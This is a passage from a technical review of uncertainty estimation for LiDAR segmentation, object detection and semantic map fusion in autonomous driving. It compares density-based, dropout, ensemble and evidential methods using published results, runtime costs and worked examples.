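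The test flagged 97.6% of the unknown points and 3.4% of the known ones. The paper gives a precision of 0.967, which assumes that known and unknown points are equally common. If 1% of the points were unknown, only about 23% of the flagged points would be unknown.

To measure epistemic uncertainty, the same paper draws 20 versions of each Gaussian from a distribution that reflects the uncertainty in its mean and covariance, then measures how much the 20 resulting classifications disagree. This sampling takes little compute because the network runs only once. In one example scan, a deep ensemble gave low uncertainty to some unknown points around cars, while the Gaussian methods gave them high uncertainty. The paper compares the methods on these maps only by eye.

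In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) compared methods numerically on the same dataset. All the methods used the same basic network, but the Gaussian versions replaced the softmax classifier with a mixture of Gaussians during training.

| Score | AUROC | Known points flagged when 95% of unknown points are caught |
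|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 20 sampled Gaussian mixtures | 0.911 | 40% |
| Entropy from one Gaussian mixture | 0.876 | 49% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, predictive entropy | 0.736 | 76% |
| Deep ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.730 | 76% |

Most of the improvement came from using a Gaussian mixture, and sampling the mixtures added another 0.034. The comparison is again uneven because the ensemble and dropout scores include aleatoric uncertainty. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that mutual information is undefined for inputs outside the training distribution, but Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues computed it for such inputs. In their photograph test, switching the ensemble from predictive entropy to mutual information raised its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06. With a similar gain here, the ensemble would still be well behind. The gain might be larger in LiDAR scans, though, because many of the ensemble's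 false alarms were at borders between classes, where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

The Gaussian scores in this table measure disagreement among 20 mixtures, so they are not densities either. If all 20 assign a point to the class car, their disagreement is zero, even if the point is far from every car in the training data. The experiment supports modelling the features with Gaussians, but it does not test low density as a warning.

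Detecting unknown points was also much harder in the 2025 test than in the 2024 test. Catching nearly all of them meant also flagging 40% of known points, compared with 3.4% in 2024. The 2025 test leaves out image positions where no pulse returned. If the 2024 test counted those positions as unknown, they would have been easy to detect, which could explain part of the gap.

### Densities fitted to LiDAR geometry

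Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, adapted the method of Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues by fitting one Gaussian per class to handcrafted descriptions of shape instead of learned features. For each LiDAR point, they take the neighbours within 25 centimetres and compute the variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\lambda_3$ of their positions along three perpendicular directions. The ratio $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/\lambda_1$ is close to 1 on a wire, and $(\lambda_2-\lambda_3)/\lambda_1$ is close to 1 on a flat surface such as a road. Fourteen numbers of this kind form the vector $x$, and the uncertainty is

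$$u(x)=-\max_c\,\log\mathcal N(x;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

The density estimate excludes the coordinates, so a point does not count as unfamiliar just because it lies in a new place. The estimate is computed without a neural network, so the same uncertainty map applies to every network in the study.

The data come from two collections scanned by aircraft, Vaihingen and AHN3, and two scanned by vehicles, Paris-Lille-3D and Toronto-3D. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair used each area for either training or testing, never both. For Paris-Lille-3D, they trained on Lille and tested on Paris. This is a much harder test than a random split.

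Two established segmentation networks then received the uncertainty as an extra input. The table shows their mIoU without and with it, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | PointNet++ | RandLA-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen | 0.345 → 0.428 | 0.304 → 0.320 |
| AHN3 | 0.361 → 0.370 | 0.278 → 0.297 |
| Paris-Lille-3D | 0.666 → 0.677 | 0.559 → 0.560 |
| Toronto-3D | 0.718 → 0.726 | 0.645 → 0.651 |

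All eight values rose, although Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair do not consider the PointNet++ gain on AHN3 reliable. Both networks otherwise received only coordinates, so the extra input also gave them new information about shape. The study has no control in which the extra input is a plain descriptor such as flatness, so the gains do not show that the uncertainty itself helped. In a third, much smaller network that already received all fourteen descriptors, the extra input raised mIoU on two datasets and lowered it on the other two.

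To test whether the uncertainty marks errors, each point was grouped with its 30 nearest neighbours into a patch. A patch counts as wrong if fewer than half its points have the correct label, and as certain if its average uncertainty is below the median for the test area. This makes about half of all patches uncertain, and marking the same number at random would catch about half the errors. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares for PointNet++ without the extra input.

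| Dataset | Wrong but certain patches, PointNet++ without → with the extra input | Share of wrong patches that are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen | 21.4% → 14.6% | 52% |
| AHN3 | 7.6% → 7.5% | 64% |
| Paris-Lille-3D | 0.27% → 0.25% | 94% |
| Toronto-3D | 3.86% → 3.86% | 42% |

The uncertainty flagged nearly all the errors in Paris, was close to chance on Vaihingen and did worse than chance in Toronto. Across both established networks, the share of patches that were wrong but certain fell in six of the eight cases. Because the uncertainty map never changes, these falls mean that the network made fewer errors or made them in different places, not that the warning improved.

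The result for AHN3 shows how return count can interfere with training-data density. Aircraft scanned the area in overlapping strips, so some bands contain many more points than others. Shape descriptors computed from the points within 25 centimetres vary with the number of points, even if the surface is the same. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair conclude that this variation broadens the Gaussians and adds noise to the estimate. 61% of the AHN3 test points also had too few neighbours for valid descriptors, and a plain count would have identified them.

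The study states that its estimate is not a Bayesian posterior. It includes no ensemble, dropout or other sampled network, so it provides no evidence on whether sampling would have flagged the errors better.

### Ambiguity and shared mistakes

Density measures whether an input is unusual, but networks also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. In Toronto, PointNet++ mislabelled nearly all of the 785,591 points on road markings. Paint is as flat as the road around it, and the study had discarded reflection strength, which would have revealed the paint. The geometry was familiar, so the density was normal. Sampling several networks would probably not have helped, because they would all have lacked the same information.

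Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues produced a similar effect by adding handwritten digits that could be read in more than one way. The densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, which is why their method also needs softmax entropy. An earlier method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, measures the distance to a central point for each class. As *probly* (2026) notes, it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An ambiguous digit between two central points can be as far from the nearest one as an object unlike any digit.

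In another like-for-like test, the team chose which digits to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting digits by low density or by an ensemble's high mutual information worked well. The ensemble's predictive entropy worked less well because it is also high for ambiguous digits.

Postels and colleagues point out that a method can detect out-of-distribution inputs without considering the network's predictions, but cannot track the network's errors without them. They tested several single-pass methods on increasingly corrupted images and on simulated driving scenes. The methods detected out-of-distribution inputs well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to how accurate the network remained.

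Sampling does not warn of mistakes that all the networks share. Three invented objects show how the two signals differ. The density threshold for 32 features is 49.5.

| Object | Squared distance to nearest class | Mutual information (bits) | Warning from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress that every network labels as a car | 300 | 0 | Density |
| Kerb that half the networks label as road and half as pavement | 30 | 0.86 | Sampling |
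| Upright carpet with the features of a pedestrian | 30 | 0 | Neither |

A vehicle that reacted to either warning would catch both the mattress and the kerb, but it would also get the false alarms of both methods. Heidrich et al. and Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner score each signal separately, so their results do not show whether combining the signals would catch more errors for the same number of false alarms.

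## Offline tests in LiDAR detection and segmentation

Public driving datasets pair recorded LiDAR scans with hand-checked labels, so researchers can check whether a network was more uncertain where it was wrong. They can also run slow methods on the same scans, because the results aren't needed in real time.

### A vehicle detector with two uncertainties

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, built an early LiDAR detector that estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It turns each scan into an overhead image in which each pixel covers a 10-centimetre square and holds the height, intensity and density of the returns there. A convolutional network picks out regions that may contain a vehicle. For each region, three fully connected layers then output the probability of a vehicle and the positions of the eight corners of a box around it.

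Only those three layers are Bayesian. Each has a dropout rate of 50%, and the network runs 40 times per scan with dropout on. The vehicle probability and the box are averages over these runs. Feng and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty in the class by mutual information, and in the box by total variance, the sum of the variances of all 24 corner coordinates. If every coordinate varied with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the total variance would be 0.24 square metres. For aleatoric uncertainty, an extra output predicts a noise variance for each coordinate. This output is trained with a loss like Kendall and Gal's and needs only one run.

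Feng and colleagues trained the network on 29 drives (9,918 scans) from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and tested it on six others (2,010 scans). They grouped the detections by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes. Average mutual information and average total variance both fell as IoU rose. Mutual information was often high for large vehicles such as trucks, which were rare in the training data, and for "ghost" objects, where the network drew a box around nothing.

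These results link epistemic uncertainty to accuracy, but they don't show how well a warning would work. Detections with an IoU above 0.8 were mostly in the low-uncertainty corner of the plot, while those below 0.1 were spread widely over it. High uncertainty was therefore more reliable as a sign of a bad box than low uncertainty was as a sign of a good one. The paper reports averages and scatter plots instead of an AUROC, so it doesn't show what fraction of ghost detections a threshold would catch.

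Distant vehicles return fewer LiDAR points, so comparing uncertainty with distance helps show whether uncertainty adds information beyond the number of points returned. A correlation of 1 would mean that uncertainty rises linearly with distance, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Uncertainty in the box position | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|
| Epistemic, from 40 dropout runs | −0.03 |
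| Aleatoric, from one run | 0.54 |

The epistemic uncertainty was therefore not just a measure of distance. In the same year, Verdoja and colleagues found that dropout uncertainty rose strongly with distance. The difference may come from what the two networks predict. Verdoja's network outputs the distance itself, and dropout tends to produce a wider spread around larger outputs. Feng's network outputs small corrections to a proposed box, which need not grow with distance. If so, the way the output is encoded partly determines whether dropout uncertainty follows distance.

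The correlation covers only vehicles that the network detected. A distant car that the network missed has no box, and so no uncertainty estimate. Warnings attached to detected objects generally have this weakness, which matters because the missed objects may be the most dangerous.

Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, had little relation to accuracy, but it rose with distance and was higher at hidden corners of a vehicle than at corners facing the sensor. Distance and a simple check for occlusion could probably reproduce much of it. Modelling it mainly helped training. With a box counted as correct above an IoU of 0.5, the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.634 for the ordinary detector and 0.651 for the one that modelled aleatoric noise. Dropout sampling alone gave 0.625, slightly lower than the ordinary detector.

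### Modelling the noise without sampling

The team's next detector kept aleatoric uncertainty but left out the sampling. In *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) added outputs that predict noise to both the region proposal stage and the box refinement stage. Training with a loss like Kendall and Gal's then gives less weight to cars that are too distant or hidden to locate precisely.

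The table gives average precision for cars, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. It is calculated for 3D boxes with an IoU threshold of 0.7. KITTI sorts the cars by difficulty. The validation figures come from data held back from the training set, and the test figures come from the benchmark's separate test set.

| Difficulty | Validation, without → with noise outputs (%) | Test, without → with noise outputs (%) |
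|---|---|---|
| Easy | 71.5 → 78.8 | 70.5 → 73.9 |
| Moderate | 63.7 → 65.9 | 55.5 → 62.6 |
| Hard | 57.3 → 65.2 | 54.4 → 56.8 |

All six scores rose. On the test set, however, the score for boxes compared from above rose or fell by less than one point. A planner that needs only an object's position on the ground would therefore gain less than the 3D scores suggest. The new detector found more of the distant and hidden cars, but tended to mistake car-like shapes, including a row of fences, for cars.

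One result casts doubt on the name "aleatoric". Most cars in KITTI point ahead, back, left or right relative to the sensor. The average uncertainty about a car's heading rose with its angle from the nearest of these directions, with a correlation of 0.99. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples of other headings. If so, an output trained to predict sensor noise also reflects the density of the training data. More data would then reduce this uncertainty, which makes it epistemic under the usual definition.

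### Uncertainty for every LiDAR point

Segmentation assigns a class to every LiDAR return, so every return can also have an uncertainty, even on an object that a detector would have missed. *SalsaNext* (Cortinhal, Tzelepis and Aksoy, 2020) estimates both kinds of uncertainty for this task. The network projects each scan onto a panoramic image of 64 by 2,048 pixels and labels each pixel. Its mIoU of 59.5% on the SemanticKITTI test set ranked first on the public leaderboard at the time.

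The epistemic part comes from the variance of repeated dropout runs. The dropout rate is chosen after training by testing a range of values and keeping the one whose uncertainty best fits the errors. The aleatoric part comes from assumed density filtering, which starts from the sensor's known noise and passes a mean and a variance through each layer instead of a single number. The final variance shows how far small measurement errors could change the output. This is narrower than ambiguity about the class, because the variance could still be low for a perfectly measured surface that might be either road or pavement.

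The main test of epistemic uncertainty plots its average for each class against the number of points in that class. Rare classes such as motorcyclist had higher uncertainty than common ones. Motorcyclist also had the lowest IoU, at 19.4%. But an engineer could get a similar ranking from a table of class frequencies, by assigning the same high uncertainty to every point labelled "motorcyclist". To improve on the table, the network would have to assign higher uncertainty to wrongly labelled motorcyclist points than to correctly labelled ones, and a plot of class averages cannot show whether it does.

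In *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation*, Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2023) ran the within-class test on a simplified SalsaNext. For each class, they removed the most uncertain points first and tracked how the IoU changed. The area between the resulting curve and the ideal one, called the AUSE, is zero if the uncertainty ranks the errors perfectly.

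The study compared three uncertainties: predictive entropy, mutual information and learned aleatoric uncertainty. The first two were computed from 30 runs of the network with dropout. For the aleatoric uncertainty, again following Kendall and Gal, the network predicts a mean and a spread for each class score. Drawing ten samples from those scores takes little time because the network doesn't have to run again.

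| Class | IoU | AUSE, predictive entropy | AUSE, mutual information | AUSE, learned aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Person | 0.29 | 2.90 | 3.70 | 2.80 |
| Bicycle | 0.21 | 2.60 | 3.56 | 2.48 |
| Bicyclist | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 19 classes | 0.50 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1.23 |

Thirty dropout runs gave no advantage here in identifying wrong labels. Predictive entropy ranked errors as well on average as the learned aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information, which isolates epistemic uncertainty, ranked them worse, especially for people and bicycles. This is understandable, since it leaves out ambiguity in the observation, which also causes errors.

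None of the rankings helped much for bicycles. Only about a quarter of the classifications were correct, yet removing the points with the highest predictive entropy barely improved the IoU.

Bicyclists get a perfect AUSE of zero only because the network never labelled a bicyclist correctly. No order of removal could improve the IoU, so the two curves were identical. Dreissig and colleagues point this out and advise reading the AUSE together with the IoU. The published average includes two such zeros, for bicyclists and motorcyclists. Without them, the average for predictive entropy rises from 1.23 to 1.38.

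They then retrained the network with a loss that gives rare classes more weight. The IoU for people rose from 0.29 to 0.56, and the AUSE of predictive entropy for that class fell from 2.90 to 0.88. Changing the training loss improved the warning for this class much more than switching between the three uncertainties did. For bicyclists, the IoU rose from 0 to 0.55, but the AUSE also rose, from 0 to 1.88, which looks worse even though the network had become much better at segmenting them. Over the 17 classes without this artefact, the average AUSE fell from 1.38 to 1.13, a much larger drop than in the published averages, which fell from 1.23 to 1.12.

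Some confident errors turned out to be faults in the labels. The dataset labelled an advertising poster as a traffic sign and a fence in a hedge as vegetation, and the network predicted a different class for each with low uncertainty. It also confidently labelled a cyclist as a person where the bicycle was only partly visible. An error-detection score counts all of these as errors that the uncertainty estimate failed to flag. Dreissig and colleagues searched for confident predictions that differed from the labels to find labels that need checking.

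### Changed scanners and unseen classes

A warning matters most when the data differ from the training data. Vassilev, Laska and Blankenbach (2024) tested a network under this condition in *Uncertainty-aware point cloud segmentation for infrastructure projects using Bayesian deep learning*. They wanted to build digital models of bridges rather than guide vehicles, but they trained the network on 56 German highway scenes from a vehicle-mounted laser scanner and kept another 14 for validation. They then tested it, without retraining, on three bridges scanned from a tripod.

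The KPConv network works directly on points in space. Vassilev and colleagues made only its last two layers Bayesian, because doing the same to earlier layers lowered accuracy and did little to improve uncertainty. One version used variational inference and the other dropout, each with 50 samples. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Test scans | Ordinary network | Variational inference | Dropout |
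|---|---|---|---|
| Highway scenes, same scanner | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Bridge 1, similar to the training bridges | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Bridge 2, with many artefacts from moving traffic | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Bridge 3, over a railway | 0.189 | 0.174 | 0.193 |

Vassilev and colleagues report that variational inference cut calibration error by an average of 25.3%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the two easier tests. On the railway bridge, which was least like the training data, every version's confidence was off by an average of at least 17 percentage points. Variational inference also lowered the mIoU in three of the four tests, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

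Their indoor experiments followed the same pattern. Variational inference cut calibration error by 83% on rooms scanned with the same kind of camera as the training data, but by only 7% on rooms in a different building, scanned with a laser.

The ordinary network was underconfident on the highway scenes and the first bridge, marking pipes as uncertain when it had labelled them correctly. Variational inference corrected some of this by raising the network's confidence. Its main effect in those tests was therefore to reduce false alarms. This is useful, but it does not show that sampling found errors the ordinary network had missed.

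In a separate experiment, Vassilev and colleagues removed six classes from the training data, including traffic signs, pipes and several kinds of barrier, but left them in the test scenes. They flagged every point whose normalised predictive entropy exceeded 0.95, then calculated the IoU between the flagged points and the points in the removed classes.

| Network | Score for finding hidden classes (%) |
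|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run | 56.4 |
| Variational inference, 50 samples | 56.5 |
| Dropout, 50 samples | 61.2 |

Dropout was the best method for hidden classes even though it was worse calibrated than the ordinary network on two of the bridges. Variational inference improved calibration but gave almost no gain on hidden classes. An engineer therefore could not have used the calibration scores to choose the better warning for unfamiliar objects. Dropout's 4.8-point gain is evidence for sampling, but the ordinary network's entropy already achieved most of dropout's performance on hidden classes. For every 61 LiDAR points that dropout flagged correctly, it made 39 errors, either missing hidden-class points or flagging known ones.

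Vassilev and colleagues also tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In one bridge, the epistemic part appeared on unusually shaped columns and pipes, while the aleatoric part was concentrated on pier caps, which look much like concrete beams. But the aleatoric part did not stay constant as the amount of training data changed. They also warn that an ordinary network computes the features that the Bayesian layers receive, so what looks like noise in the scan may be a flaw in those features.

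### Langevin training across several vehicles

In *Channel-Driven Decentralized Bayesian Federated Learning for Trustworthy Decision Making in D2D Networks*, Barbieri, Simeone and Nicoli (2022) studied a different way to obtain the weight samples. Five simulated vehicles jointly train a small network to recognise six kinds of road user or object from LiDAR points. They exchange weights by radio but do not share their training data. The training set has only 40 examples of each kind, so a single trained network is likely to be overconfident.

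Each vehicle combines its weights with those of its neighbours, takes a training step on its own data and adds noise:

$$w_k^{\text{new}}=\sum_j c_{kj}\,w_j-\eta\,\nabla f_k(w_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_k .$$

Here $w_k$ is vehicle $k$'s set of weights, and the numbers $c_{kj}$ determine how much it takes from each neighbour. $f_k$ is the vehicle's share of the negative log posterior, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\xi_k$ is standard Gaussian noise. The update is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics with an added averaging step.

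Barbieri and colleagues use the noise that a radio link already adds as the noise the formula requires. The vehicles all transmit their weights at once, as analogue signals that add up in the air, so each receiver gets the sum it needs. The receiver then scales the signal so that the radio noise has the required variance, $2\eta$. If the radio noise is too strong, it no longer matches the formula well.

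The comparison method trained a single network by the same kind of exchange, but with digital messages and no added noise. Across 2,400 validation examples, Langevin training gave clearly better calibration when the radio signal was strong enough. It was also more accurate when the signal was strong or every vehicle could reach every other, but less accurate when the signal was weak and there were fewer links. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact values.

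Part of the difference between the two methods may come from lost information rather than the Bayesian approach, because the digital method had to round and discard weights to fit the available radio capacity, while the Langevin method sent them all. A fairer test would give both methods perfect links.

The samples may also be nearly identical. Barbieri and colleagues keep only the last 100 of the 15,000 steps in each run. With their step size of 0.0001, the added noise alone would typically move a weight by about 0.14 over those 100 steps, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1. For weights that the data barely determine, the samples therefore cover only a small part of the posterior. The proof that the method converges also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of a neural network. The study measured calibration and accuracy on familiar classes, so it does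 not show whether the spread would warn of an unfamiliar object.

### Methods that need one run

Broader comparisons have made evidential learning a serious rival to sampling. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on three datasets with three network designs. The networks assign a class to each cell of a top-down grid around the vehicle, a view that planning software commonly uses. They scored each method on calibration, on detecting misclassified cells, and on detecting out-of-distribution cells. They identified weaknesses in the existing methods and found evidential learning promising. They also proposed a new loss for data in which some classes are rare, a rarity that made pedestrians and bicycles hard for Dreissig's network.

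In the usual form of evidential learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and these amounts determine both the predicted class and its certainty. Training often produces far too much evidence, so designers add a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. *Invascal* (Turacan, Reichert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this penalty can substantially reduce accuracy on classes that matter for safety.

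Their remedy separates the two roles. One output gives ordinary class probabilities $\pi_k$, and another gives a single strength $s$ for the pixel. With $K$ classes, the final probability is

$$p_k=\frac{1+s\,\pi_k}{K+s}.$$

If the strength $s$ is zero, all classes are equally likely, and as $s$ grows very large, the final probabilities approach $\pi_k$. The strength changes the confidence but never the preferred class. In an example from Turacan and colleagues, a network with three classes gives the preferred class a probability of 0.90. A strength of 1 reduces this to 0.48, while a strength of 30 gives 0.85.

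They train the strength through the fraction $q=s/(K+s)$, which is the weight on $\pi_k$. The loss pulls $q$ towards the probability that the network gave to the correct class, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose a network with 19 classes predicts a class with probability 0.99 for a certain kind of point, but is right only half the time. The correct class then gets about 0.99 in half the cases and almost 0 in the others, so $q$ settles near 0.5. The final confidence is $0.5\times0.99+0.5/19$, or about 0.52, which is close to the true accuracy.

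The correction suits an overconfident network but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident. Suppose a network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. It gives the remaining 0.2 to a single other class, which is correct whenever the prediction is wrong. This network is already calibrated, but the average probability it gives the correct class is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, and the correction lowers its confidence to about 0.56.

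Turacan and colleagues tested the method with SalsaNext and a second network on suburban, urban and rainy rural scans. They compared it with ordinary training, dropout, ensembles and three older evidential losses. They report consistently better calibration than ordinary training, with competitive accuracy and minimal extra computation. They consider dropout and ensembles better estimators of uncertainty than softmax confidence, and object mainly to the extra computation they need.

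The study uses the same classes for training and testing, so it does not test for unknown objects. The training rule gives little reason to expect success with them, because the strength is learned only from labelled examples and nothing forces it to be low for an object unlike any of them, such as a mattress on the road. Sampling offers no guarantee either, but dropout's result on the hidden infrastructure classes is direct evidence that it can help. The case for sampling is weaker for familiar classes, since Dreissig's 30 dropout runs ranked errors no better than an uncertainty learned for a single run.

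### The cost of extra runs

Engineers have measured the time sampling takes more precisely than its benefits. One value in the table was calculated by assuming that SalsaNext makes 30 dropout runs one after another.

| System | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Feng's first detector, 40 dropout runs | Not given | About 3,300 ms per scan |
| Feng's second detector, learned noise | 70 ms per scan | 72 ms per scan |
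| SalsaNext, 30 dropout runs | 41 ms per scan | About 1,160 ms per scan (calculated) |
| KPConv, 50 samples, whole network repeated | 26.5 s for the test set | 1,310 s for the test set |
| KPConv, 50 samples, last layers repeated | 26.5 s for the test set | 254 s for the test set |

Feng and colleagues concluded that their first detector was too slow to use in a moving car. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 46 metres in the 3.3 seconds the detector needs for one scan. Newer hardware than their Titan X processor would shorten this time, but it would also speed up an ordinary network. The second detector added only 2 milliseconds. Neither of its times in the table includes the 97 milliseconds needed to prepare each scan, so the whole system still took longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans.

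Cortinhal and colleagues describe SalsaNext as a real-time system that processes 24 scans a second, but that speed excludes the uncertainty calculation. On the same processor, only two full runs of the network would fit into 100 milliseconds, and two samples give a very rough estimate of a variance. Repeating only the last layers would not help with SalsaNext in its present form, because it has dropout in nearly every block.

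Vassilev and colleagues stored the output of the ordinary part of KPConv and repeated only its two Bayesian layers. This cut the running time by a factor of five, but it was still almost ten times that of the ordinary network. Such a delay matters little for a map, but in a moving vehicle, perception that takes 40 milliseconds with an ordinary network would take almost 400.

### Which errors could cause harm

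All of these scores count errors but don't measure their consequences. In segmentation, objects with more points also carry more weight. A pedestrian 50 metres away may return about 15 points, while a long hedge at 10 metres returns several thousand. An AUROC computed over all points would barely change if the warning missed every point on the pedestrian. Scores for each class, such as Dreissig's, partly correct this imbalance, but they still give the same weight to a pedestrian behind a fence as to one in the lane.

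EPSM, a metric proposed in 2025, addresses this problem by weighting perception errors by their potential harm. Its formula is different, but a simple calculation using impact speed in place of harm illustrates the principle. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and can stop in about 14 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared. A pedestrian stands in the lane 30 metres ahead, and the car starts braking as soon as the network recognises them.

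| Error | How long it lasts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge beside the road labelled as grass | 10 seconds | 0 |
| Pedestrian missed | 1 second | 0 |
| Pedestrian missed | 1.5 seconds | 29 km/h |

If the error lasts one second, the car has 16 metres left and stops in time, but if it lasts 1.5 seconds, the car has only 9 metres left and hits the pedestrian. Scoring each scan separately would give 10 wrong scans in the first case and 15 in the second, without showing that only the longer error causes a collision.

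Weighting can also change which warning looks better. Suppose a recording contains 100 errors, and only one of them would lead to a collision. Warning A flags 90 errors but misses the dangerous one, while warning B flags 60, including the dangerous one. If both raise the same number of false alarms, A has the better error-detection score. Weighting the errors by impact speed reverses the ranking, because only the dangerous error then has any weight and only B flags it.

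Such weights depend on assumptions about braking, the car's path and what the pedestrian does. They also have to cover false alarms. Otherwise, a warning that is always on would score well, even though unnecessary sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

A recording also cannot show how a warning would have changed the drive, because it contains only the scans collected at the original speed. A car that slowed when its network first became uncertain would have collected more scans of the pedestrian before reaching the last 14 metres, and the network might have corrected its mistake.

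## Using uncertainty to combine observations and to locate the vehicle

The offline tests scored each scan separately, but a map merges many views of the same place. The network's uncertainty about each view can determine how much that view counts.

### Weighting each view of a map cell

The usual way to merge class labels is to start from equal probabilities, multiply them by the network's probabilities for each new view and rescale the result to sum to one. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey, describes probabilistic updating of this kind as the dominant approach for dense maps. Uncertainty can enter as an exponent $a_t$ on the prediction $p_t$ from view $t$:

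$$P(c)\propto\prod_t p_t(c)^{a_t}.$$

The plain rule sets every $a_t$ to 1. A weight of 0 ignores a view, and a weight of 2 counts it twice.

Morilla-Cabello and colleagues calculate the weight from the disagreement between 32 dropout runs. They take $\alpha=-\log\Sigma_e$, where $\Sigma_e$ is the variance of the sampled probabilities for a class, and divide it by the largest $\alpha$ the cell has received so far. They also replace 30% of every prediction with equal probabilities for all classes. This limits the effect of one overconfident prediction, but the cell then needs more views before its class becomes clear.

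Suppose a cell contains a pedestrian, and the network classifies it as either pedestrian or pole. In a near view, 10 of 20 sampled networks give pedestrian a probability of 0.79 and the other 10 give 0.81. In a far view, 17 networks give 0.03 and three give 0.83, for an average of 0.15. The variances are 0.0001 for the near view and 0.082 for the far one, so $\alpha$ is 9.2 and 2.5, respectively. The weights are therefore 1 and 0.27.

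| Fusion rule | Probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 |
| Mixing only | 0.46 |
| Weighting only | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The plain rule multiplies the near view's odds of pedestrian over pole, which are 4, by the far view's odds of 0.18. The product is 0.72, so the cell's label changes from pedestrian to pole. Weighting raises the 0.18 to the power 0.27, which gives 0.62. The product is then about 2.5, and the cell keeps its pedestrian label.

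If the networks had disagreed about the correct view and agreed on the wrong one, the same weights would have lowered the probability of pedestrian from 0.41 to 0.20. Weighting therefore helps only if the networks disagree more about wrong views than about correct ones. In the street scans that Dreissig and colleagues tested, disagreement was worse than predictive entropy at ranking errors.

Morilla-Cabello and colleagues tested their rule indoors, using networks trained on other images. The table gives the mIoU of the finished maps.

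| Fusion rule | Simulated rooms (%) | Real rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, ordinary network | 36.1 | 25.8 |
| Mixing only | 39.4 | 25.9 |
| Weighting only | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| Both | 42.0 | 30.0 |

In the real rooms, the whole gain came from weighting. The mixing-only version also averages the 32 runs, so its score suggests that averaging alone did almost nothing. The gain was uneven across classes, with IoU rising from 11.7% to 31.4% for windows but falling from 31.9% to 12.6% for televisions. The real-room figures come from only three recordings.

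A simpler option is to leave uncertain predictions out of the map. *Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2024) combines an uncertainty threshold with a smoothing range that adapts to each point. On two off-road datasets, its maps were about as accurate as those of the same group's earlier system and more accurate than those of the other continuous mapping methods.

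### When repeated views share an error

Multiplying probabilities treats the views as independent evidence. Frames taken from almost the same position are not independent, because whatever misled the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 50 nearby views each favour a class with probability 0.51. Multiplication turns these into a combined probability of 0.88, even though each view is nearly a coin toss. With 200 such views, the combined probability would be 0.9997.

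Weighting by disagreement slows this process but does not stop it. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example waits at the far position for one second and collects ten copies of the wrong view.

| Fusion rule | Pedestrian, one wrong view | Pedestrian, ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.41 | 0.0000001 |
| Weighted product | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.21 |

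With the weighted product, three copies are enough to change the label to pole. After ten copies, the map gives pole a probability of 0.97, although three of the 20 sampled networks still give pedestrian the highest probability in every frame. The geometric mean and the average also produce this wrong label, but with no more certainty than the individual views.

Better-calibrated predictions for each image do not solve the problem either. Correia Marques and colleagues applied temperature scaling to two segmentation networks, then used the plain rule to build maps of 100 indoor scenes. They averaged the calibration error over classes so that common classes would not dominate.

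| Network and calibration | Error in single images | Error in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Segformer, none | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer, tuned on images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer, tuned on maps | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet, none | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet, tuned on images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet, tuned on maps | 0.656 | 0.177 |

A Bayesian neural network with well-calibrated predictions would probably have the same trouble, since the error comes from the way the map combines them.

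Choosing the temperature by the calibration of the finished map worked much better. Under the plain rule, dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 10 has the same effect as giving every view a weight of 0.1, so ten identical views count as one. Verdoja and colleagues' factor of 0.01 on the log-odds works the same way. But one temperature cannot suit every cell, because a temperature that is right for a wall the camera saw 100 times will make a cell seen only once far too uncertain.

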